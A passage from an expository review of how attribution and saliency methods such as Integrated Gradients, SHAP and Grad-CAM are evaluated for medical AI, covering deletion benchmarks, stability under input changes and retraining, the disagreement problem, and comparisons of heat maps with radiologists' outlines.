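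The size of the average attributions only weakly predicted the size of the effects. The rank correlation was 0.26 with a linear probe, for which SHAP and IG are identical, and 0.28 for both methods with a small neural network as the probe. A correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation in ranks. The signs of the attributions did not predict the direction of the effects. Those correlations were between −0.16 and −0.05, and none was statistically significant.

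The attributions' failure to match the direction of the effects is less serious than it seems, because the researchers averaged the signed attributions over 2,000 sentences. With the linear probe, a feature's average attribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between its mean in those sentences and its mean in 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference and its sign are mostly due to chance. The probe's weights alone correlated at 0.41 with the direction of the effects.

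Attributions for single sentences are closer to what a doctor would see than averaged attributions are. Among the features active in a sentence, the correlation between attributions and the direction of the effect averaged 0.14 with the linear probe and 0.09 with the neural one. These correlations are higher than those for averaged attributions, but still weak. SHAP and IG explained the probe, while the interventions changed the language model, which may use the same features differently. The low correlations could therefore come from the probe, the attributions or both.

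For the neural probe, attributions from SHAP, IG and the gradient multiplied by the input had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, and agreed much less with the measured effects. Agreement between two methods is therefore poor evidence that either is right.

The researchers also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a clause expressing an opinion to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked the affected features above others 79% of the time. When they deleted the only opinion word, it did so 52% of the time, hardly better than chance. If this pattern also holds for medical networks, attributions will be least helpful when the evidence is that something is missing, such as the P wave in atrial fibrillation.

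### Benchmarks on medical data

*Advancing Explainable AI in Medicine* (Metsch, 2025) reports the most favourable recent results for IG and SHAP. Its benchmark, BenchXAI, covers clinical records, medical images and signals, and biomolecular data. It repeats each evaluation over many random training/test splits, so the ranking does not depend on a single split. DeepLIFT, DeepLiftShap, GradientShap and IG performed consistently well across data types, while the results of some other methods varied widely.

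*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* compared 17 methods on 20 measures, in 7,560 combinations of method, measure, network and data. Expected gradients ranked highest. The measures often conflicted, so a researcher who uses only a few can get an unreliable ranking.

The medical results show the same conflict:

| Study and data | Test | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Signal or noise?*, ECGs | Deleting 30% of the samples | SmoothGrad, then DeepLiftSHAP, plain gradient, gradient × input | Grad-CAM |
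| *Signal or noise?*, ECGs | Randomising the weights | IG, GradientSHAP, DeepLiftSHAP and six others | SmoothGrad, plain gradient, guided backpropagation |
| Siegel and colleagues, brain scans | Known signal | SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT, gradient × input | Grad-CAM, LRP |
| Dad and colleagues, tissue | Deleting 10% of the nodes | IG, compared with Grad-CAM and random choice | Random choice |
| Metsch, several types | BenchXAI | DeepLIFT, DeepLiftShap, GradientShap, IG | Varied |

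In every row, the methods that did well include some that compare the patient with a baseline, but not always the same ones. DeepLIFT and its SHAP version have the most consistent record, although neither satisfies implementation invariance. Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test but did badly in the ECG deletion test and on the brain scans. Choosing a method by its result on one test is therefore risky, and a hospital should test the method on the network and type of data it will be used for.

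### From a benchmark score to a patient's chart

A high deletion score means that, on average, the network's output depends more on the highlighted inputs than on others, given one method of replacing the deleted inputs. The score doesn't measure whether the network should depend on them. In the planted-shortcut experiments, for example, the ideal map highlighted a hospital tag, a shortcut the network should not have used.

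An average score can also hide failures for particular patients. A method that picks out the right inputs for 90 patients in 100 and the wrong ones for the other 10 may still score very well, and a patient's attribution chart won't show which group that patient is in. A developer can check a single case by running the network again with that patient's top-ranked inputs deleted, then with random inputs deleted for comparison.

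Even then, the check covers only the order of the bars, not their length. In the fictional intensive-care chart, lactate had +12 points, age +6 and low blood pressure +5. If a method had reported +20, +2 and +1 instead, the check would delete the same inputs in the same order and give exactly the same score. A good score could suggest that the network relied more on lactate than on age, but not that it relied on lactate twice as much.

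## Tests of whether attributions stay the same

An attribution chart can change even when the patient has not. The photograph may be slightly brighter, the developers may have retrained the network, the software may have drawn a different random sample, or the analyst may have switched attribution methods. Only the variation from random sampling is always an error. A brighter photograph can alter the network's output, a retrained network may use different inputs, and two methods may measure different things, so a faithful attribution may have to change too.

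### Small changes to the input

A common stability score is Spearman's rank correlation (ρ). The software computes one attribution map for the original image and one for a slightly altered copy, ranks the pixels in each map by attribution, and correlates the two rankings. The score is 1 if the rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) compared Integrated Gradients (IG) with Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, on a network that sorts skin lesions into four diagnoses. They altered each image in six ways that should not affect a diagnosis: more brightness, more contrast, a gamma correction (which mainly shifts the mid-tones), a slight blur, JPEG compression, and halving the resolution before restoring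 the original size. Their stability score is the average of (ρ + 1)/2 over the six changes, so a score of 0.5 means no correlation. The table also converts the scores back to correlations.

| Images (16 in each set) | IG: score | IG: ρ | Grad-CAM++: score | Grad-CAM++: ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images from the training sources | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Smartphone photographs | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
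| Clinical images from a third collection | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.08 |

IG was much steadier than Grad-CAM++. Grad-CAM++ also varied so widely between images that its average correlation must have been negative for some of them. One possible reason is that Grad-CAM++ computes a coarse grid and enlarges it. If the grid has 7 by 7 cells, a change in one cell moves about a thousand pixels up or down the ranking together.

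Part of IG's advantage may come from the photograph rather than the network. IG multiplies the averaged gradients by the difference between the photograph and the baseline, and this difference keeps almost the same pattern when the photograph is slightly brighter. The audit also covers only one trained network and doesn't report how similar the maps of two different lesions are. If those maps correlate at 0.6, a correlation of 0.78 for the same lesion is less impressive.

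A program that always marks the centre of the image, without using the network, would get a perfect score of 1.00 on this test. Its maps would also look plausible, because people usually photograph a lesion in the middle of the frame.

The audit's examples show that stable maps can accompany wrong diagnoses. Shakir and colleagues show one correct and one incorrect prediction from each set of images, with a stability score averaged over the two methods. In two of the three pairs, the wrong prediction had the more stable map. In one of these, the network classified a melanoma as a harmless mole with 91% confidence, and the map's stability score was 0.90. The map may still be faithful, since the network may have relied consistently on the wrong features.

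A low score can also be misleading, because the map should change if compressing the image changes the network's prediction. The audit does not report how much the predictions changed. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) describes earlier measures that allow for this by dividing the change in the attributions by the change in the input, in the network's internal activity or in its logits. A large change in the map is more worrying when the logits have barely changed.

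How much a change matters also depends on the size of the attribution. Karthiga, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-semantic graph fusion for explainable depression risk trajectory mapping*, replaced words with synonyms or reordered words in 100 social media posts. The SHAP values in their depression-risk network changed by an average of 0.023, which they consider evidence of robustness. That change is small for a word with a SHAP value of 0.5, but it exceeds the entire value for a word at 0.02.

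People can also alter attributions deliberately, as Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) note in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*.

### Retraining the network

Retraining a network from a different random start usually gives about the same accuracy but different attributions. *Signal or noise?* found a correlation of 0.52 between the attributions of ECG networks. Karthiga and colleagues trained their network ten times and found a much higher average correlation between runs, 0.94, for the SHAP values of the 20 most important words. Its F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and sensitivity) were between 0.912 and 0.916.

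The runs had more in common than runs trained from scratch would, because each started from the same pretrained language model, RoBERTa, and most of the starting weights were identical. The comparison covered only the 20 most important words, leaving out weaker ones whose attributions may vary more. The labels came from the Reddit communities in which people had posted, not from clinical diagnoses, and words such as "hopeless" may separate those communities so clearly that every run learns to use them.

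*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) retrained a deep network on gene data, changing only the random seed, and found that some features had positive attributions in some runs and negative ones in others. An ensemble of boosted decision trees, retrained the same way, gave essentially the same explanation each time.

According to the paper, such a reversal does not prove that a gene affects the networks' predictions differently. In a network with two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits. Suppose that, for a feature with value x, one network computes a disease logit of x and a healthy logit of 0, and another computes −x and −2x. The difference is x in both, so they give every patient the same probability. For a patient with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, IG attributes +2 to the feature when explaining the first network's disease logit and −2 when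 explaining the second's. Explaining the difference between the logits would give +2 for both. Researchers who compare retrained networks should therefore explain this difference or the probability, not a single logit.

### Unstable explanations or different networks

When attributions change after retraining, either the method has failed or the networks differ. If one network relies on haemoglobin and an equally accurate one relies on haematocrit, a faithful method must give them different attributions. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates variation introduced by the estimator from variation between trained models, which may reflect differences in their behaviour.

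*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for cases where equally good models reach the same decision from different features. It measures this by comparing the models' most important features, but cautions that low agreement does not prove the models use different mechanisms, as the two-logit example shows.

Running both networks on altered records, for example with haematocrit changed but haemoglobin left the same, can help show whether conflicting attributions reflect a difference between the networks. If only one network's prediction changes, the networks differ, and their attributions should too. If both predictions respond alike to every change tested but the attributions still conflict, the cause is more likely to be the attribution method, its settings or the choice of output. A few tests can't rule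 out a difference on other inputs, but they take much less computation than retraining.

Differences between explanations matter to patients even when they reflect real differences between the networks. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) points out that advice on how to change a decision can change if a developer selects a different type of model with equivalent predictions. It proposes a reliability score for each case that measures how consistent the explanation is across such models. A low score would give a doctor reason not to treat the largest bar in the explanation as a fact about the patient, although the bar might still describe the installed network accurately.

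### Attributions from an ensemble

Averaging attributions over several trained models makes them more stable. Janizek (2022), in *Understanding Biomedical Machine Learning Models*, tested this on 240 synthetic datasets designed to resemble gene-expression data, where thousands of correlated features make attribution difficult. All the attribution methods tended to do poorly under realistic conditions, but explaining an ensemble made the attributions more stable and better at identifying the relevant genes.

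The method, EXPRESS, compares linear models, boosted trees and neural networks, then trains many models of whichever kind predicts best and computes Shapley values for the ensemble. Janizek applied it to 133 combinations of 46 cancer drugs, tested on tumour samples from 285 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. The attributions pointed to a group of genes involved in blood cell development. The benefit comes from averaging, so it does not depend on the models being deep networks.

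If lactate's attribution varies between independently trained networks with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the average over 16 networks has a standard deviation of 1 point, because the standard deviation falls with the square root of the number of networks. Averaging does not reduce mistakes that every network shares. If all 16 have learned to rely on a hospital's metal marker, the averaged map will highlight it as strongly as the individual maps do.

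An averaged chart can still be wrong for the one network that a hospital uses, and this limitation also applies to the averaging that Caraker and colleagues proposed. The hospital could instead make its predictions with the whole ensemble. If the charts use IG or marginal SHAP with a shared baseline or background set, their average is then an exact attribution for the ensemble's average output, because both methods are linear in the model. However, the hospital would have to run and explain 16 networks instead of one.

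### Random sampling in the estimator

Estimators that rely on sampling, such as KernelSHAP and expected gradients, can give different numbers for the same patient and network. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* recommends treating each such attribution as one draw from a distribution. Repeating the calculation shows how wide that distribution is.

Conti and colleagues turn these repeated runs into a measure of how much of a ranking to trust. They estimate the distribution of each feature's attribution and compute how far the distributions of neighbouring features overlap. The distance is 0 when two distributions coincide and 1 when they do not overlap at all. If both are bell curves with standard deviation σ and their averages are Δ apart, the distance is

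d = [2Φ(z) − 1] / Φ(z), with z = Δ/(2σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. An explanation is then k-stable if k is the largest number of top-ranked features whose distances from one another all reach a chosen threshold.

In the fictional intensive-care chart, lactate had +12 points, age +6 and low blood pressure +5. Suppose that each attribution varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point and the threshold is 0.9. The 6-point gap between lactate and age gives a distance of 0.999, while the 1-point gap between age and low blood pressure gives only 0.55. The explanation is therefore 2-stable.

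The definition behind that result compares only features within the top k. The result confirms that lactate ranks above age, but age might still swap places with blood pressure on the next run. Every explanation is therefore at least 1-stable, even if its first two features are indistinguishable. To know whether the first k features belong in the top k, a doctor would also need to check the gap between the last of them and the next feature.

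Conti and colleagues ran each method 50 times on 50 cases from each of four datasets. With a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), SHAP was at least as stable as LIME for all 50 cases in the diabetes data and for 74% of those in the heart disease data. On the diabetes data, SHAP's values were identical across runs to many decimal places. The study used forests, single trees, support vector machines and logistic regressions on datasets with few features. A deep network with hundreds of inputs would therefore probably need many more samples to reach the same stability.

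### The disagreement problem

Two attribution methods can give different attributions for the same prediction even when neither has sampling error. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem. They interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs, but hardly at all about the exact values.

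The researchers built six measures from these answers. Four compare the top k features, ranked by the size of their attributions. Suppose two methods explain the same intensive-care prediction as follows.

| Rank | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lactate, +12 | Lactate, +16 |
| 2 | Age, +6 | Age, −6 |
| 3 | Low blood pressure, +5 | Urea, −5 |
| 4 | Urea, −4 | Sodium, +4 |

- Feature agreement is the share of the top k that both lists contain. Lactate, age and urea appear in both, so it is 3/4.
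- Rank agreement also requires the same position. Only lactate and age qualify, which gives 2/4.
- Sign agreement requires the same sign but not the same position. Lactate and urea qualify, which also gives 2/4.
- Signed rank agreement requires both. Only lactate qualifies, which gives 1/4.

The remaining two measures use a set of features that the user selects. Rank correlation compares the two methods' orderings of that set, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

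Feature agreement is easy to overrate when there are few features. One of the datasets, on criminal defendants, had seven features, and the researchers compared the top five. Two lists of five from seven features must share at least three, so the score cannot fall below 0.6, and random lists would average 0.71.

The experiments included neural networks for tables, news articles and photographs, but used no medical data. On the defendants' data, IG agreed closely with the gradient multiplied by the input, and the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, but methods from different pairs disagreed. On news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, the pixel rankings from IG and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001, while KernelSHAP and LIME, which were applied to larger regions of the image, had a correlation of 0.90.

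Some of this disagreement arises because the methods correctly measure different things. For a linear model 2x₁ + x₂, with a patient at (1, 4) and a baseline of (0, 0), the gradient is (2, 1), which ranks the first feature higher. IG gives (2, 4), which ranks the second higher. This difference would explain the two pairs, because IG and the gradient multiplied by the input both take account of the patient's values, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do not multiply by them.

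People choosing between conflicting charts rarely reason this way. In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, researchers and engineers saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. When they were asked how they resolve such conflicts, 86% of their answers were arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or admissions that they didn't know.

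*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the network so that attribution methods agree more. If the training works by making the network closer to linear, IG and SHAP agree for a good reason, because they give the same attributions for linear models when they use the same reference inputs. But the methods can also agree when both are wrong, as Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiment on a language model suggested.

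### A benchmark on hospital records

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2024) tested explanations on records from Australian hospitals in *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models*. Their subtitle, "Untrustworthy but could be useful", summarizes the result. Their 2023 preprint, *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, describes the two tasks, which were to predict whether an adult on a ward would trigger an alarm for deterioration within eight hours and whether a child would return to hospital within 30 days.

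The researchers ran logistic regression, XGBoost (a tree-based model) and a densely connected neural network five times each. They used SHAP to explain XGBoost, and both SHAP and Deep Taylor Decomposition (DTD) to explain the neural network. DTD passes the network's output back through its layers and produces only positive values. They did not test IG.

For the deterioration task, the first run produced these rankings over all patients:

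| Rank | Neural network, SHAP | Neural network, DTD | XGBoost, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oxygen saturation | Number of recorded vital signs | Length of stay |
| 2 | Length of stay | Length of stay | Oxygen saturation |
| 3 | Systolic blood pressure | Oxygen saturation | Systolic blood pressure |
| 4 | Number of recorded vital signs | Systolic blood pressure | Number of recorded vital signs |
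| 5 | Oxygen flow rate | Oxygen flow rate | Lowest oxygen saturation |

Changing only the explanation method left the same five features at the top, though just two kept their ranks. Changing the model but keeping SHAP replaced one of the five. For the neural network on the readmission task, SHAP and DTD shared three of their top five features.

Explanations for single patients agreed much less. The methods all agreed on the top feature in 84% of correctly predicted deteriorations, on the top two in 20% and on the top three in fewer than 3%. For readmission, they agreed on the top feature in 55% of cases and on the top two in fewer than 1%. These comparisons changed both the model and the method, so they cannot show which caused the disagreement. Many of the features also overlap, such as oxygen saturation and its lowest value, so two different lists may describe the same clinical problem.

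The 84% agreement rate is hard to reconcile with another result in the preprint. An administrative feature such as length of stay ranked first for 37% of patients with XGBoost but only 2.7% with DTD. If the patients were the same, the two explanations must have differed for at least a third of them. The two models may have predicted different patients correctly, but the true agreement rate could well be lower than 84%.

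The direction of the largest bars was more dependable. SHAP values for the neural network and XGBoost had the same sign for the leading feature in 99% of deterioration cases and 97% of readmission cases. Agreement fell to 86% and 75% over the top five features, and to 58% and 41% over all features. The last two figures are roughly what chance would give, so the direction of the small bars is not very informative.

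Retraining had less effect on SHAP's rankings over all patients, which were described as insensitive to retraining, while DTD was the least consistent. A companion study by Brankovic and colleagues, who ran both studies, is *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*. It used a convolutional network instead of the dense one, and the SHAP and DTD rankings shared only two of their top five features for deterioration and one for readmission. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* describes a study by Stenwig and colleagues in which SHAP rankings for deaths in intensive care also differed between models, and often from medical knowledge.

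Unusually, the hospital's system had recorded which vital sign set off each alarm in the deterioration data, so the attributions could be checked against the recorded trigger. The top feature matched the trigger in 48% of cases for XGBoost with SHAP, 69% for the neural network with SHAP and 73% for the network with DTD. Excluding patients whose top feature was administrative raised the figures to between 75% and 80%.

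Brankovic and colleagues conclude that the explanations are not trustworthy enough to guide treatment but may help people find faults in a model. The trigger check supports caution about treatment, but it does not measure faithfulness. If a network predicted a fall in oxygen saturation from fast breathing several hours earlier, a faithful chart would put breathing rate first, and the benchmark would count it as wrong. XGBoost may likewise have scored low because it did rely heavily on how long patients had been in hospital.

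## Comparisons with experts' markings on medical images

Brankovic and colleagues could check attributions against a hospital's alarm records. For medical images, researchers usually ask radiologists to outline the abnormality, then measure how well the saliency map overlaps the outline. This tests plausibility, although some studies treat the result as evidence of whether an explanation can be trusted.

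### Scoring a map against an outline

Suppose an X-ray consists of 1,000 squares. A radiologist outlines 50 of them, the map highlights 100, and 30 squares are in both sets. Researchers use several scores:

- Intersection over union (IoU) divides the shared squares by the squares in either set, which gives 30/120, or 0.25.
- The hit rate is the share of images in which the map's strongest point falls inside the outline.
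- The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) doesn't require a fixed cut-off for what counts as highlighted. At each possible cut-off it considers precision (here 30/100) and recall (here 30/50). A perfect map scores 1, and a random one scores about the outline's share of the image, here 0.05.

Scores for the overlap between saliency maps and experts' outlines need a baseline, because many abnormalities tend to appear in the same place from patient to patient. A program that shaded the middle of every chest X-ray would overlap well with the outlines of enlarged hearts. One simple baseline is the average outline, in which each pixel's value is the share of training patients whose outlines cover it. If a saliency map scores no better than this baseline, its score is not evidence that the map contains anything specific to the patient.

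### Eight methods on chest X-rays

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), a preprint that later appeared in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues compared saliency maps with experts' markings on X-rays of pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and pneumonia. The markings were exact outlines for pneumothorax and boxes for pneumonia.

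The eight methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients (IG) with 25 steps, IG with SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, a combination of the last two, and XRAI, which builds on IG but ranks whole regions instead of single pixels. For comparison, the researchers also trained networks specifically to locate the disease.

| AUPRC | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
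| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI, the best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average outline or box | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| IG with SmoothGrad, the worst method | 0.024 | 0.160 |

XRAI was the only method that significantly beat the average outline. Its scores also varied greatly between patients. On pneumothorax, the standard deviation was 0.240, larger than the average score.

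Plain IG scored below the average outline on both diseases. On pneumonia, its maps of a trained network overlapped the boxes no better than its maps of a network with random weights (p = 0.83). A random network has learned nothing about pneumonia, so any overlap must come from the image. Pneumonia usually appears as a bright patch, and IG with a black baseline tends to highlight bright patches regardless of what the network has learned.

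Arun and colleagues also applied three criteria that don't involve the outlines:

- **Weight randomisation.** After randomisation, a map had to resemble the original less than maps of two different X-rays resemble each other. IG and XRAI failed on both diseases, while Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation passed on both.
- **Repeatability.** Maps from two separately trained networks of the same design had to have a structural similarity above 0.5, on a scale where identical maps score 1. IG failed on both diseases. XRAI passed, with 0.643 on pneumothorax and 0.836 on pneumonia.
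- **Reproducibility.** Maps from two different network designs had to pass the same threshold. IG failed again. No method passed on pneumothorax, and three did on pneumonia.

IG therefore failed every criterion on both diseases. The randomisation result may not generalise, however, because in *Signal or noise?* IG passed a similar test on ECGs and guided backpropagation failed it. The 0.5 threshold for the other two criteria is only the midpoint of the scale, and maps that are faithful to retrained networks may have to differ.

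The advice to use a detection or segmentation network to locate disease is better supported. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2026) asked general models to point to abnormalities without using heat maps. GPT-5 was right 49.7% of the time, compared with 59.9% for a network built for the task and 80.1% for radiologists.

### Seven methods compared with radiologists

Radiologists disagree about where an abnormality ends, so a perfect score is an unrealistic standard for saliency maps. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2022) measured this disagreement. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten findings on a test set of 668 X-rays, and three others marked the same findings independently. The study scored the second group's markings and the saliency maps against the reference outlines.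 It counted only X-rays on which the network had correctly detected the finding, so missed diagnoses did not lower the maps' scores.

IG, DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, LRP and occlusion (which hides parts of the image in turn) all did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, so the detailed comparison used it.

| Grad-CAM compared with radiologists | IoU | Hit rate |
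|---|---|---|
| Average over ten findings | 26.6% worse | 29.4% worse |
| Lung lesions, the widest gap | 76.2% worse | 65.9% worse |
| Findings on which it was significantly worse | 5 | 7 |
| Findings on which it was significantly better | 2 | 0 |

Small abnormalities and those with complicated shapes had the lowest scores. Saporta and colleagues suspect that this is partly because Grad-CAM computes a grid of only 14 by 14 cells and stretches it over the whole X-ray. On consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's IoU was 56% higher than the radiologists'. This may be more because consolidation is hard to outline than because the map is good. The radiologists' highest average IoU, for enlarged hearts, was only 0.72.

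The IoU scores for IG and DeepLIFT were computed on smoothed maps, which look different from the raw maps a doctor would see. The raw maps are speckled, so the researchers first averaged each one over squares 100 pixels wide for IG and 50 for DeepLIFT, sizes they had chosen using separate validation images. The hit rate needed no smoothing, but it depends on a single pixel, so it is fragile when the map is speckled.

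Grad-CAM's lead in overlap with experts' markings also doesn't mean it is more faithful to the network. It did worst in the ECG deletion test and often missed the known signal in brain scans, where DeepLIFT did well. A hospital that chose a method by overlap could therefore get one that describes the network poorly.

### Vision-language models and average anatomy

In a more recent audit, accepted at the MICCAI 2026 conference on medical image computing, researchers at IIIT Hyderabad compared radiologists' markings with heat maps from four vision-language models, which take an image and a question and write an answer. The audit used three public datasets and an additional group of patients with pneumothorax.

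The audit's heat maps were attention maps, which show how much weight a model gives each part of the image while producing its answer. These weights are an intermediate step in the calculation. Unlike Integrated Gradients and SHAP attributions, they don't divide the output among the inputs, so the audit is not direct evidence about either method.

MAIRA-2 had the best overlap, followed by MedGemma-4B and then LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5. But according to a Russian news report, *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), the maps were no more accurate on typical cases than simple templates of average anatomy. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma located a finding in the particular image only when it differed clearly from the average. Because a template already does well on typical cases, a dataset made up mostly of them can hide the difference between a map and a template.

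Two radiologists also judged the maps in a study of 124 cases. The New Indian Express reported that they preferred MedGemma's maps to MAIRA-2's, although MAIRA-2 ranked higher on overlap. The researchers suggest that a broader map may be more useful because radiologists also examine the area around an abnormality. With only two readers, the preference could reflect personal taste.

In other work, radiologists do tend to give higher ratings to heat maps with greater overlap. In *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (2025), two radiologists rated heat maps from an image-generating model, and their ratings correlated with IoU at 0.46 and 0.43. Overlap therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ratings, which makes it a rough measure even of what radiologists find convincing.

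The Hyderabad team also found that the models located disease less well without diagnostic information. Its principal investigator said the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heat map. If so, a correctly placed map may be a result of the diagnosis rather than the evidence for it.

### Why a faithful map may miss the lesion

Poor overlap with the experts' markings could mean that a map is a bad explanation or, as Saporta and colleagues point out, that it is a good explanation of a network that relies on something the experts didn't mark.

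| | The map matches the network | The map does not match the network |
|---|---|---|
| The network relies on the lesion | Good overlap | Usually poor overlap |
| The network relies on something else | Poor overlap | Usually poor, but good if the map happens to cover the lesion |

Suppose a network relies on the lesion in 70 of 100 X-rays and on something else in the other 30, and an attribution method produces maps that are faithful to the network for 80% of each group. Suppose also that unfaithful maps never overlap the lesion. Then 44 maps have poor overlap, of which 24 are faithful and 20 are unfaithful. Discarding all 44 would therefore remove more faithful maps than unfaithful ones.

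Doctors often treat pneumothorax with a chest tube, for example, so a network can learn to recognise the tube instead of the air. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that much of the tube may lie outside the experts' outline. A map that highlighted the tube would then score badly, even though it would be the most useful map for someone auditing the network. In the other study, the network detected support devices with an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's strongest point fell on the device only 36% of the time. Either the coarse map missed thin tubes and wires, or the network partly relied on other signs that a patient was seriously ill.

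Evidence outside the expert's outline can be medically relevant rather than a shortcut. Doctors judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with the width of the chest, so a good network may need the edges of the chest as well as the heart. A lack of normal lung markings near the chest wall helps reveal a pneumothorax, but it may be hard to show on a map that something is missing.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, measured overlap and dependence separately. They covered small patches of each X-ray with grey, one at a time, and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer changed. This produced an occlusion map showing which patches the answer depended on. They then measured how much of each map fell inside the radiologists' boxes.

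| Model | Occlusion map inside the boxes | Attention map inside the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 15% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3% | 20% |
| LLaVA-RAD | 0.5% | 7% |

For Qwen3-VL, the attention map would get the better overlap score, even though the parts of the image that affected the answer were mostly elsewhere. LLaVA-RAD gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so a faithful map of its answers should be almost blank. Models can do well on some tests without using the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only version of MedGemma was right on 84% of 80 cases, compared with 81% for a human reader.

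Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested IG on MedGemma. The correlation between IG's attributions and the size of the occlusion effects was −0.28 for MedGemma itself, and −0.21 and −0.28 for two fine-tuned versions. Occluding the patches that IG ranked highest therefore tended to affect the answer slightly less than occluding others. This is stronger evidence against IG than a low overlap score, because it is based on what changed the model's answer. Occlusion still has the weaknesses of deletion tests, such as unnatural inputs.

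Their overlap results are harder to interpret. On a second dataset, no map from a vision-language model had more than 22% of its weight inside the radiologists' outlines, which they count as a failure. But one of the ordinary X-ray classifiers they used as positive controls reached only 21%.

### Using overlap scores

Overlap with experts' markings indicates whether a saliency map can show a doctor where the disease is. On current evidence, saliency maps locate disease less accurately than radiologists or networks trained for the purpose. Comparing a map with the average outline across patients, especially in atypical cases, can also show whether the map contains information about the particular patient.

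A plausible map is much weaker evidence that a diagnosis is correct. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained networks on X-rays from one US hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and used the AUC to test how well this concentration separated correct positive findings from false ones.

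| Convolutional network | Original hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the Grad-CAM map | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| The network's own confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

For SHAP, computed with expected gradients on a smaller sample, the AUC was 0.454 at the original hospital and 0.556 in Hanoi. Adding the Grad-CAM measure to a confidence-based error detector calibrated at the original hospital never improved the AUC by more than 0.011. It made the detector worse in Hanoi, because predictions with concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at the original hospital but more often right in Hanoi.

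This measure is looser than overlap, since a map can concentrate on the chest and still miss the lesion. But Chapagai and colleagues describe an audit of false positives by Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, which reached a similar conclusion about overlap with radiologists' boxes. False positives can have plausible maps because a network that wrongly reports pneumonia has usually found something in the lungs that resembles it, and a faithful map will highlight that area.

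Researchers must show that the network relies on the lesion before they can use overlap with experts' markings to judge whether an attribution map is faithful to the network. They could replace the lesion with realistic healthy tissue and, as a control, make similar changes elsewhere in the image. If only replacing the lesion removes the diagnosis, a map that gives the lesion no weight has missed something the diagnosis depended on.

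## Experiments that vary the network's architecture

People often assume that a network's predictions become harder to explain as the network becomes more complex. If so, a hospital that wants explanations should choose a smaller network and accept some loss of accuracy. This argument depends on three premises: gradients get noisier as developers add layers, one number per feature leaves out more information as features interact more, and accurate prediction requires a complex network.

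### The argument from complexity

A network with a single input between 0 and 1 shows what depth can do to gradients:

t(x) = 2x − 4 × ReLU(x − 1/2)

The output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so the graph is one tooth with slopes of 2 and −2. Feeding the output into a second copy of the network produces two teeth with slopes of 4 and −4. Ten copies in a row produce 512 teeth, and the gradient switches between 1,024 and −1,024 about every thousandth of the input's range. The gradient at one point is almost useless for predicting the effect of a realistic change in the input.

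Integrated Gradients (IG) still satisfies completeness at any depth. For x = 2/3 and a baseline of 0, the output and the exact attribution are both 2/3, however many copies there are. Depth only makes the integral harder to compute. With 200 steps, software gets exactly 2/3 for one copy, but for ten copies it can only get multiples of about 6.8, because each of the 200 gradients is either +1,024 or −1,024. Many more steps would reduce this error. With many features, however, even the exact attributions of such a jagged network could be scattered over the input.

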